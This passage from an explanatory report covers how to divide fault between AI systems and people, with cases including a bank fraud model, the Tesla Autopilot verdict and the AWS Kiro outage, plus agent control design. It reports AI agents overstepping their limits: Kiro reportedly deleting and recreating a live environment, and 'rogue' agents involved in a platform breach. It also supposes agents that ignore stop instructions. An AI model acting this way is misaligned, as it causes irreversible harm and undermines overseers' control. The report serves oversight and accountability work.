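N is the investigator's value judgement about how much costs matter, which the formula makes explicit. A larger N gives costs less weight. Suppose an ordinary-looking alert has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, and a phone call would reduce the chance of missing the fraud to 5%. Releasing the payment without a call then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of missing it. If N is 40 minutes and a call takes 10, the analyst's blame is 7.5 points. On a busy day, when a call would delay other customers by the equivalent of 30 minutes, the blame is 2.5 points. With an N of 400 minutes, the figures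 would be 9.75 and 9.25.

The analyst's fault can be judged by the probabilities she should have known, even if she had different ones in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would apply this standard to a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he has not read the warning that came with it. Likewise, an analyst who never looked at the age of the recipient's account cannot defend herself by saying that she saw nothing suspicious.

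Fault is harder to divide within a group. Suppose five managers vote unanimously to decline payments at 0.95 without review, and each knows the other four will vote yes. No single vote makes a difference, so each manager's individual blame is close to zero, although the committee could have decided otherwise. Halpern had earlier developed a measure of responsibility for groups with Hana Chockler. It assigns each person 1/(N + 1), where N here is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before that person's choice became decisive. If two of the other managers had voted no, the vote would have been 3 to 2 and each remaining yes vote would have been decisive, so N is 2 and each manager's responsibility is one third. For the landlord's deposit, the model's error and the analyst's error each get a responsibility of 1, because each is already decisive.

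This measure also has some experimental support. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a study in which people played a counting game in groups and then rated each player's responsibility. The measure predicted their ratings better than a simple counterfactual test did.

Qi and colleagues apply causal models to a system that, much like the bank's, decides easy cases itself and passes uncertain ones to a person. They compare each error with what a person would have decided alone. They call the error avoidable if the person would have got the case right, and hold the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases responsible. They call it inevitable if the person would have made the same mistake. For an inevitable error, they hold the person responsible if the system passed on the case, and the AI and the designer responsible if it did not.

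A test of this method used chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one in place of the reviewing doctor. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable. Another 83 were inevitable and had not reached the "doctor", and the remaining 2 were inevitable and had reached it. The reviewer was therefore responsible for 2 errors, and the AI and the designers were responsible for the other 156.

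The scheme correctly points to the rule that decides which cases a person sees, which investigators can easily overlook. But it fits the bank's wrongful blocks badly. Compared with analysts working without the score, it counts 136 of the 170 blocks as avoidable and assigns the fault for them to the AI and the designers. That would excuse an analyst who refused a payment without reading anything, as long as she would have released it without the score. The scheme seems designed for errors that no person reviewed, and it has no category for a reviewer whom the AI misled.

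Deciding without AI may also be an unfair comparison for a bank that could never have people review every payment. Qi and colleagues account for cost savings when they judge a whole system, but not when they assign fault for a single error.

### From causal share to fault

None of these methods divides fault by itself, because fault also requires a standard that someone failed to meet. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught mock jurors three tests for fault before asking them to judge harm involving generative AI. The tests were whether the party took too little care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the party could have foreseen it.

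In the holiday flat case, the bank knows that the model misses about 300 frauds a day. If the provider disclosed this and the bank had good reasons for its threshold, perhaps nobody was at fault, although the score and the threshold both contributed. In the car case, the analyst is at fault only if she missed something that a proper review would have revealed. In the landlord's case, the model's false alarm and the analyst's refusal were equally necessary to the outcome, but the analyst could bear all the fault or none.

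The experiment also shows what can happen if an investigator assigns fault to the model. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI, and 36% of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

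In 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company. These cases had no professional reviewer, but a bank that first assigns half the fault to the model and later has to reassign that half could easily give it to the analyst. The bank should divide fault only between people and organisations from the start.

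Lawmakers can specify which parties share fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between an AI system's developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law applies to some discrimination claims about automated decisions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide fault for a fatal crash between the driver, George McGee, and Tesla, whose Autopilot system he was using. On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to CBT News. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

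*Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law School, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. These percentages reflect the jury's judgment of how badly each had behaved, not a formula or a measure of how much each caused the crash. McGee could have braked if he had watched the road, so his inattention fully meets the but-for test. The plaintiffs argued that the crash would not have happened without Tesla's defects and misleading claims either.

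Tesla's share of the damages was also larger than its share of the fault. The jury set total damages at $329 million, according to CBT News, of which $200 million was to punish Tesla. Tesla was found 33% responsible, so it owed 33% of the remaining $129 million, or about $42.6 million, plus the whole $200 million. This came to about 74% of the total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so the percentages did not determine what he paid.

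The punitive damages depended on a separate standard, gross negligence. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the instructions defined this as conduct so reckless that it amounted to conscious disregard or indifference to people's lives, safety or rights. A company's conduct can meet that standard even if the company bears the smaller share of the fault for a crash.

Under other liability rules, Tesla could have had to pay a different amount for the same 33% share of fault. Under joint and several liability, for example, the victims could have collected all of the compensation from Tesla, which would then have had to recover McGee's share from him. An investigator who assigns a percentage of fault should therefore know how it will be used.

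The verdict may still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September the plaintiffs argued there that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside and blamed the crash solely on the driver's recklessness.

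### A procedure for one incident

The bank can investigate a single payment in seven steps. The table applies them to the landlord's deposit, with invented findings.

| Step | Log entries needed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the harm and the action that led directly to it | Outcome and time of the payment, who or what took the final action, the complaint | An analyst refused £1,500 at 15:10. The customer paid £120 for a hotel. |
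| 2. Reconstruct what the software did | Input data as they were at the time, model version, score, thresholds and who approved them | Version 4 gave a score of 0.91. The thresholds were the approved ones. |
| 3. Reconstruct what the analyst could know and do | Contents of the screen, records opened, calls made, time spent, other alerts waiting | She decided in 25 seconds and opened no records. The landlord's account was nine years old. She had made six calls that day, and three alerts were waiting. |
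| 4. Choose an alternative for each step and apply the but-for test | Stored inputs for rerunning the model, results of trials with hidden scores | A score below 0.80 or a release would each have prevented the harm. |
| 5. Find the standard that applied to each person and company | Accountability boundary and procedures in force that day, training records, contract with the provider | Analysts must check the recipient's account before refusing a payment. The provider must report known weaknesses. |
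| 6. Check who failed to meet a standard and could have foreseen the harm | Warnings, who received them and when, earlier complaints, later actions | In March the provider warned that version 4 scores first payments to new recipients too high. The head of fraud operations read this but did not tell the analysts. |
| 7. Assign each failure to a person or company and correct it | Decision, reasons, compensation, changes made and their dates | The analyst skipped a required check. The head of fraud operations kept back a warning. The bank pays the customer £120. |

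The model caused part of the harm, but the provider had disclosed the weakness and, on these facts, is not at fault. The bank can compensate the customer, retrain the analyst and pass on the warning without dividing the fault into percentages. It would need percentages only if it had to share the £120 with someone, for example under its contract with the provider.

Different log entries would change the result. If the analyst had checked the landlord's account, found that it was two days old, and already made her 18 calls, refusing the payment might have been reasonable.

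The bank has to save the input data when the decision is made. An account that was two days old then may be a month old when an investigator reruns the model, and the new score may be lower. The bank also has to run hidden-score trials, in which analysts judge cases without seeing the model's score, before an incident occurs, because an analyst who has already seen the score can't judge the case as if she hadn't.

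Some log entries will be missing. If there is no record of what was on the analyst's screen, the bank cannot prove that she ignored it. The bank should not hold the missing entry against her, because it decides what the system records.

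## Where the boundary lies when an AI agent acts by itself

The invented bank's fraud model only produces scores, and rules that a manager chose in advance turn each score into an action. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with permissions in other systems. An agent meant to protect customers from fraud might read a customer's records, send her a message, hold her payment or freeze her account. The bank would know which actions the agent could take, but not which it would take in her case.

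### Permissions take the place of thresholds

The bank's main choice with an agent is which of its actions the bank's other systems will accept. These permissions are stronger than instructions because an agent told not to close accounts may still try to close one, and the attempt will fail only if the agent lacks permission. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester calls AI guardrails "suggestions rather than hard boundaries" in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

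The easiest way to set up an agent is to give it the permissions of the employee it works for. But those permissions were safe partly because the employee works slowly and may notice when something looks odd. An analyst who may freeze any account might freeze 20 in a day, while an agent with the same permission could freeze one every second. If a faulty update made it do so at two in the morning and the bank took 20 minutes to notice, 1,200 customers would lose access to their money. At ten minutes per account, employees would need 200 working hours to check and unfreeze them all.

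Overrides also come later when an agent acts by itself. An analyst who disagrees with a fraud score can decide what to do with the payment while it is still on hold, but an agent may have finished before anyone looks. An employee can lift an account freeze quickly, but that doesn't undo a rent payment that failed in the meantime. If an agent releases money to a fraudster, the bank may never get it back. The bank therefore has to work out what an override could still achieve after each type of action, and require approval beforehand where it could achieve very little.

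### A boundary for an agent that freezes accounts

Suppose the bank wants an agent to stop fraudsters who have taken over customers' accounts. A fraudster can empty an account within minutes, so an agent that always waited for approval would often be too late. The bank therefore lets the agent freeze an account for one hour but requires an analyst's approval for a longer freeze.

| Field | Entry | Who answers for it inside the bank |
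|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop fraudsters who have taken over a customer's account. No other use. | Head of fraud operations, as the agent's owner |
| Permitted without approval | Read account and payment records, message the customer, freeze an account for up to one hour. | Head of fraud operations |
| Approval needed first | Extend a freeze, lift one early, release a held payment. | The analyst who approves |
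| Never permitted | Move money, close accounts, change contact details, change its own permissions, use an employee's login. | Head of IT security |
| Limits | 20 freezes in any hour by day and 6 at night. £200 a day for paid identity checks. | Chief risk officer |
| Stop conditions | The agent reaches a limit, attempts a forbidden action or receives records more than a day old, or analysts reject 3 of its last 10 freezes. | Head of fraud operations |
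| Default action | A freeze ends after one hour unless an analyst extends it. Payments already on hold stay there. | Head of fraud operations |
| Switching it off | The duty incident manager may withdraw all its permissions at any hour. Analysts take over. | Chief risk officer |
| Repair | The bank lifts a wrongful freeze, offers to resend failed payments and pays any late fees. | Head of customer service |
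| Record | Case number, agent version, data read, every action attempted, and who approved it. | Head of fraud operations |

The hourly limits depend on how many analysts are at work. If it takes ten minutes to check a freeze, four analysts can check 20 within the hour, but a single analyst on the night shift can check only 6. With a higher limit, some freezes would expire before anyone had looked at them, and a fraudster might get back into the account.

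With the night limit, the faulty update would freeze 6 accounts instead of 1,200. But the agent would also stop after 6 freezes if a gang had really taken over 50 accounts. The duty incident manager would then have to find out whether the bank was facing an attack or a fault, and would need the authority to raise the limit.

Separate software has to count the freezes and enforce the stop conditions, since a faulty agent may count wrongly. The incident manager stops the agent by withdrawing its permissions, because a faulty agent may also fail to follow an instruction to stop.

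The head of fraud operations answers for the agent's one-hour freezes, even though nobody approved them individually, because she owns the agent and its permissions. An analyst answers for an extension only if she had the time and information to refuse it. The bank still answers to the customer, and in California, AB 316 would stop it from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously.

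### The Kiro outage

A December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows how much depends on an agent's permissions. It involved Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon had launched in July. The Financial Times reported the outage on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption.

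The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Employees described another incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

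Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions granted to whoever uses it, and said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and users configure which actions it can take, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

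| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | It deleted and recreated an environment | Its public statement neither confirms nor denies this |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent act without intervention | An engineer's role had too many permissions, and the involvement of AI was a coincidence |
| Second approval | The engineers did not need one | It introduced mandatory peer review afterwards |
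| Scale | A 13-hour interruption | An "extremely limited event" affecting one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Another incident | At least two outages in live systems | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The last point may partly depend on wording. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and in its statement to The Decoder it referred to safeguards introduced after "these events", in the plural. There may have been a second, internal incident that Amazon does not count as an AWS outage.

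The two accounts of the cause are easier to reconcile than they sound. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's role had been narrower, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Both the broad role and Kiro's choice could therefore pass the but-for test. Amazon can reasonably deny that Kiro was at fault, because software cannot be, but Kiro's choice may still have been a cause. Comparing Kiro to "any developer tool" does not settle what the software decided.

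### Which facts would settle the dispute

Kiro's log and the engineer's instructions would show who chose the deletion. If the engineer told Kiro to delete the environment, the engineer made that choice and Kiro carried it out. If the engineer asked Kiro to fix a small bug, Kiro chose the deletion, which was a far more drastic remedy than the task suggested.

The log should also show whether Kiro asked for approval. Amazon's description of the default setting does not establish whether it was on in December. If a request clearly named the deletion and the engineer approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If somebody had switched the requests off, investigators should look at that person and whoever allowed it.

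Fault also depends on how the engineer got the role. Knowingly choosing the wrong one is a user error, but if an administrator granted the excessive permissions, the engineer may not have known about them.

Reports differ on the missing second approval. The Decoder says AWS would normally require it of its engineers, while Gizmodo says Kiro itself normally requires it. If AWS required approval for engineers' manual changes but not for changes made through an agent, its managers had left a way around their own control. If Kiro normally required two approvals, the question is why the engineer's permissions removed that safeguard.

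Amazon claims that the same thing could happen without AI, but almost any error is possible. A better test would compare how often it happens with and without AI. Amazon could give Kiro and a group of engineers the same task, with the same permissions, on copies of the system. If Kiro deleted the environment in 10 of 100 trials and the engineers never did, it would be hard to call the involvement of AI a coincidence. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

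After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The new rule fits both accounts, since a colleague might have noticed the broad permissions or stopped the deletion. The rule implies that one engineer's mistake should not be enough to interrupt a service, and only the company could have imposed it on everyone. It is therefore difficult to put all the fault on the engineer, although the new rule doesn't prove that Amazon had been careless before.

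The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. This matters because a colleague who approves only the access may never see the agent's plan to delete something an hour later.

Amazon described a later error differently. Its retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

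This time Amazon also accepted that its own systems had played a part, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that they had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". It denied reports that senior engineers must sign off on their junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, and told Roytburg that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

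AI laboratories face the same question when their own models act without authorisation. In October 2026 Reuters reported that "rogue" agents developed by OpenAI had been involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The word "rogue" suggests the agents were to blame, but it doesn't identify who gave them access or who was watching them. Blaming a misconfigured test is more useful, because a person configured the test and someone can correct it. That explanation is still incomplete until the laboratory establishes who checked the configuration and why one mistake was enough to let an agent reach somebody else's systems.

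### Do people read what they approve?

Prior approval protects customers only if the person approving reads the request, and a survey of software developers gives some reason to doubt that people will. SonarSource, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,100 developers and published the results in January 2026. TechTarget reports that 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project's shared code.

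The survey is only indirect evidence about agents, because it did not measure how often developers approve an agent's requests or how long they spend on them. Developers who skip the first check may also expect colleagues or automatic tests to find the errors later, but a later check would come too late for a deletion that takes effect at once. Still, the survey suggests that distrust alone does not make people check, which fits the Wharton experiments in which people followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers.

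Pressure to use an agent may make approval more careless. Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week and tracked how many did, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. No public evidence links this goal to the December outage. But an engineer with such a target has a reason to let the agent work, and may resent approval requests that interrupt it.

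The number of approval requests also matters. Suppose the invented bank's agent works on 100 cases a day and takes 12 steps in each, most of them harmless, such as opening a record. If it asked for approval at every step, analysts would get 1,200 requests a day, which would take 200 minutes even at ten seconds each. They would approve eleven harmless steps for every one that could hurt a customer, and might soon approve that one just as quickly.

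Under the boundary in the table, analysts would see only the 100 requests to extend a freeze. At ten minutes each, these would take 1,000 minutes, slightly more than a working day for two analysts. That is five times as long as clicking through all 1,200 would take, but the analysts can check the records and phone the customer.

A high approval rate, like a low override rate, would not prove that the analysts were careless. The bank could test them with planted cases here too, such as a request to extend a freeze on the wrong customer's account. It would have to use copies of accounts so that a mistaken approval harmed nobody.

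### When one agent hands work to another

Investigating becomes harder when several agents share a case. Suppose the bank uses four. The first collects the facts, the second summarises them, the third decides whether to freeze the account, and the fourth writes to the customer.

A customer changes her phone number at a bank branch, where an employee checks her passport. The first AI agent records the change and the passport check. The second shortens the record to "phone number changed yesterday", which is true but omits the check. The third treats a new number followed by a large payment as a sign of an account takeover and freezes the account. The fourth sends her the standard message.

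Each agent's log shows a completed task and no error. The passport check appears only in the first log, so the freeze looks reasonable to anyone who reads only the third. An investigator has to compare the logs to find that the fault lies in the summary, or in the instructions of whoever told the second agent to be brief.

Small losses also add up. If each of four agents passes on everything important in 98% of cases, and their errors are independent, something important is lost in about 8% of cases (1 − 0.98⁴), although each agent's owner could truthfully report an error rate of 2%.

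The bank can make such cases traceable by giving all the agents the same case number and recording exactly what each one received and sent. The original evidence should be attached to the summary so that an analyst can check it before she extends a freeze. One person also has to be responsible for the whole sequence, because four owners could each show that their own agent had worked.

Permissions need the same care. The first agent is only allowed to read records, but it could still cause a freeze by asking the third agent for one. A request from another agent should never count as approval, and the payment system should check the third agent's limits every time.

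Amazon's March incident involved a similar chain, with a person at the end. Someone left an outdated page on the wiki, an agent drew a wrong conclusion from it, and an engineer acted on the agent's advice. A log of the final change might show only the engineer's name. To divide the fault, Amazon would also need to know whether the agent had shown its source and the date of the page, and who was supposed to keep the page up to date.

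### What American bank regulators have published

American regulators' joint guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC announced that it, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) would issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

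That joint request does not seem to have appeared by the end of November 2026. In June, a Reuters story published by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described it as planned. The FDIC has published its own request, which mentions agentic AI but concerns how the agency examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

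By October the three regulatory agencies were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, whether they can trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to the sources cited by Khaleej Times. The invented bank could answer most of these questions from its table.

On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, American federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems more capable than people. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still covers models such as the bank's fraud score. A bank whose agent acted on that score would therefore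 have to consult both texts.

The OCC bases the strength of controls on what could happen if a system fails, however simple the technology. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The most critical tier covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or their money. An agent that freezes accounts would probably belong in that tier. Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), also expects close attention to systems that release fraud holds. The invented bank's agent may release these holds only with approval.

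For agents, the OCC suggests "least-privilege" permissions, which allow only what the task requires, as well as rate limits and tested ways to stop the agent. Examiners may also ask whether reviewers have enough expertise, information, time and authority to reject an action. Greenberg Traurig notes the OCC's concern that a high volume of approvals can weaken oversight. After a failure, a bank may need to identify every affected customer, assess the harm to each and have an independent party verify the remedy, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

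None of this binds banks. The OCC wrote the framework for examiners, does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and does not prescribe fixed controls for each tier. An examiner could ask why the hypothetical bank allows 20 freezes an hour, but no American rule sets a maximum.
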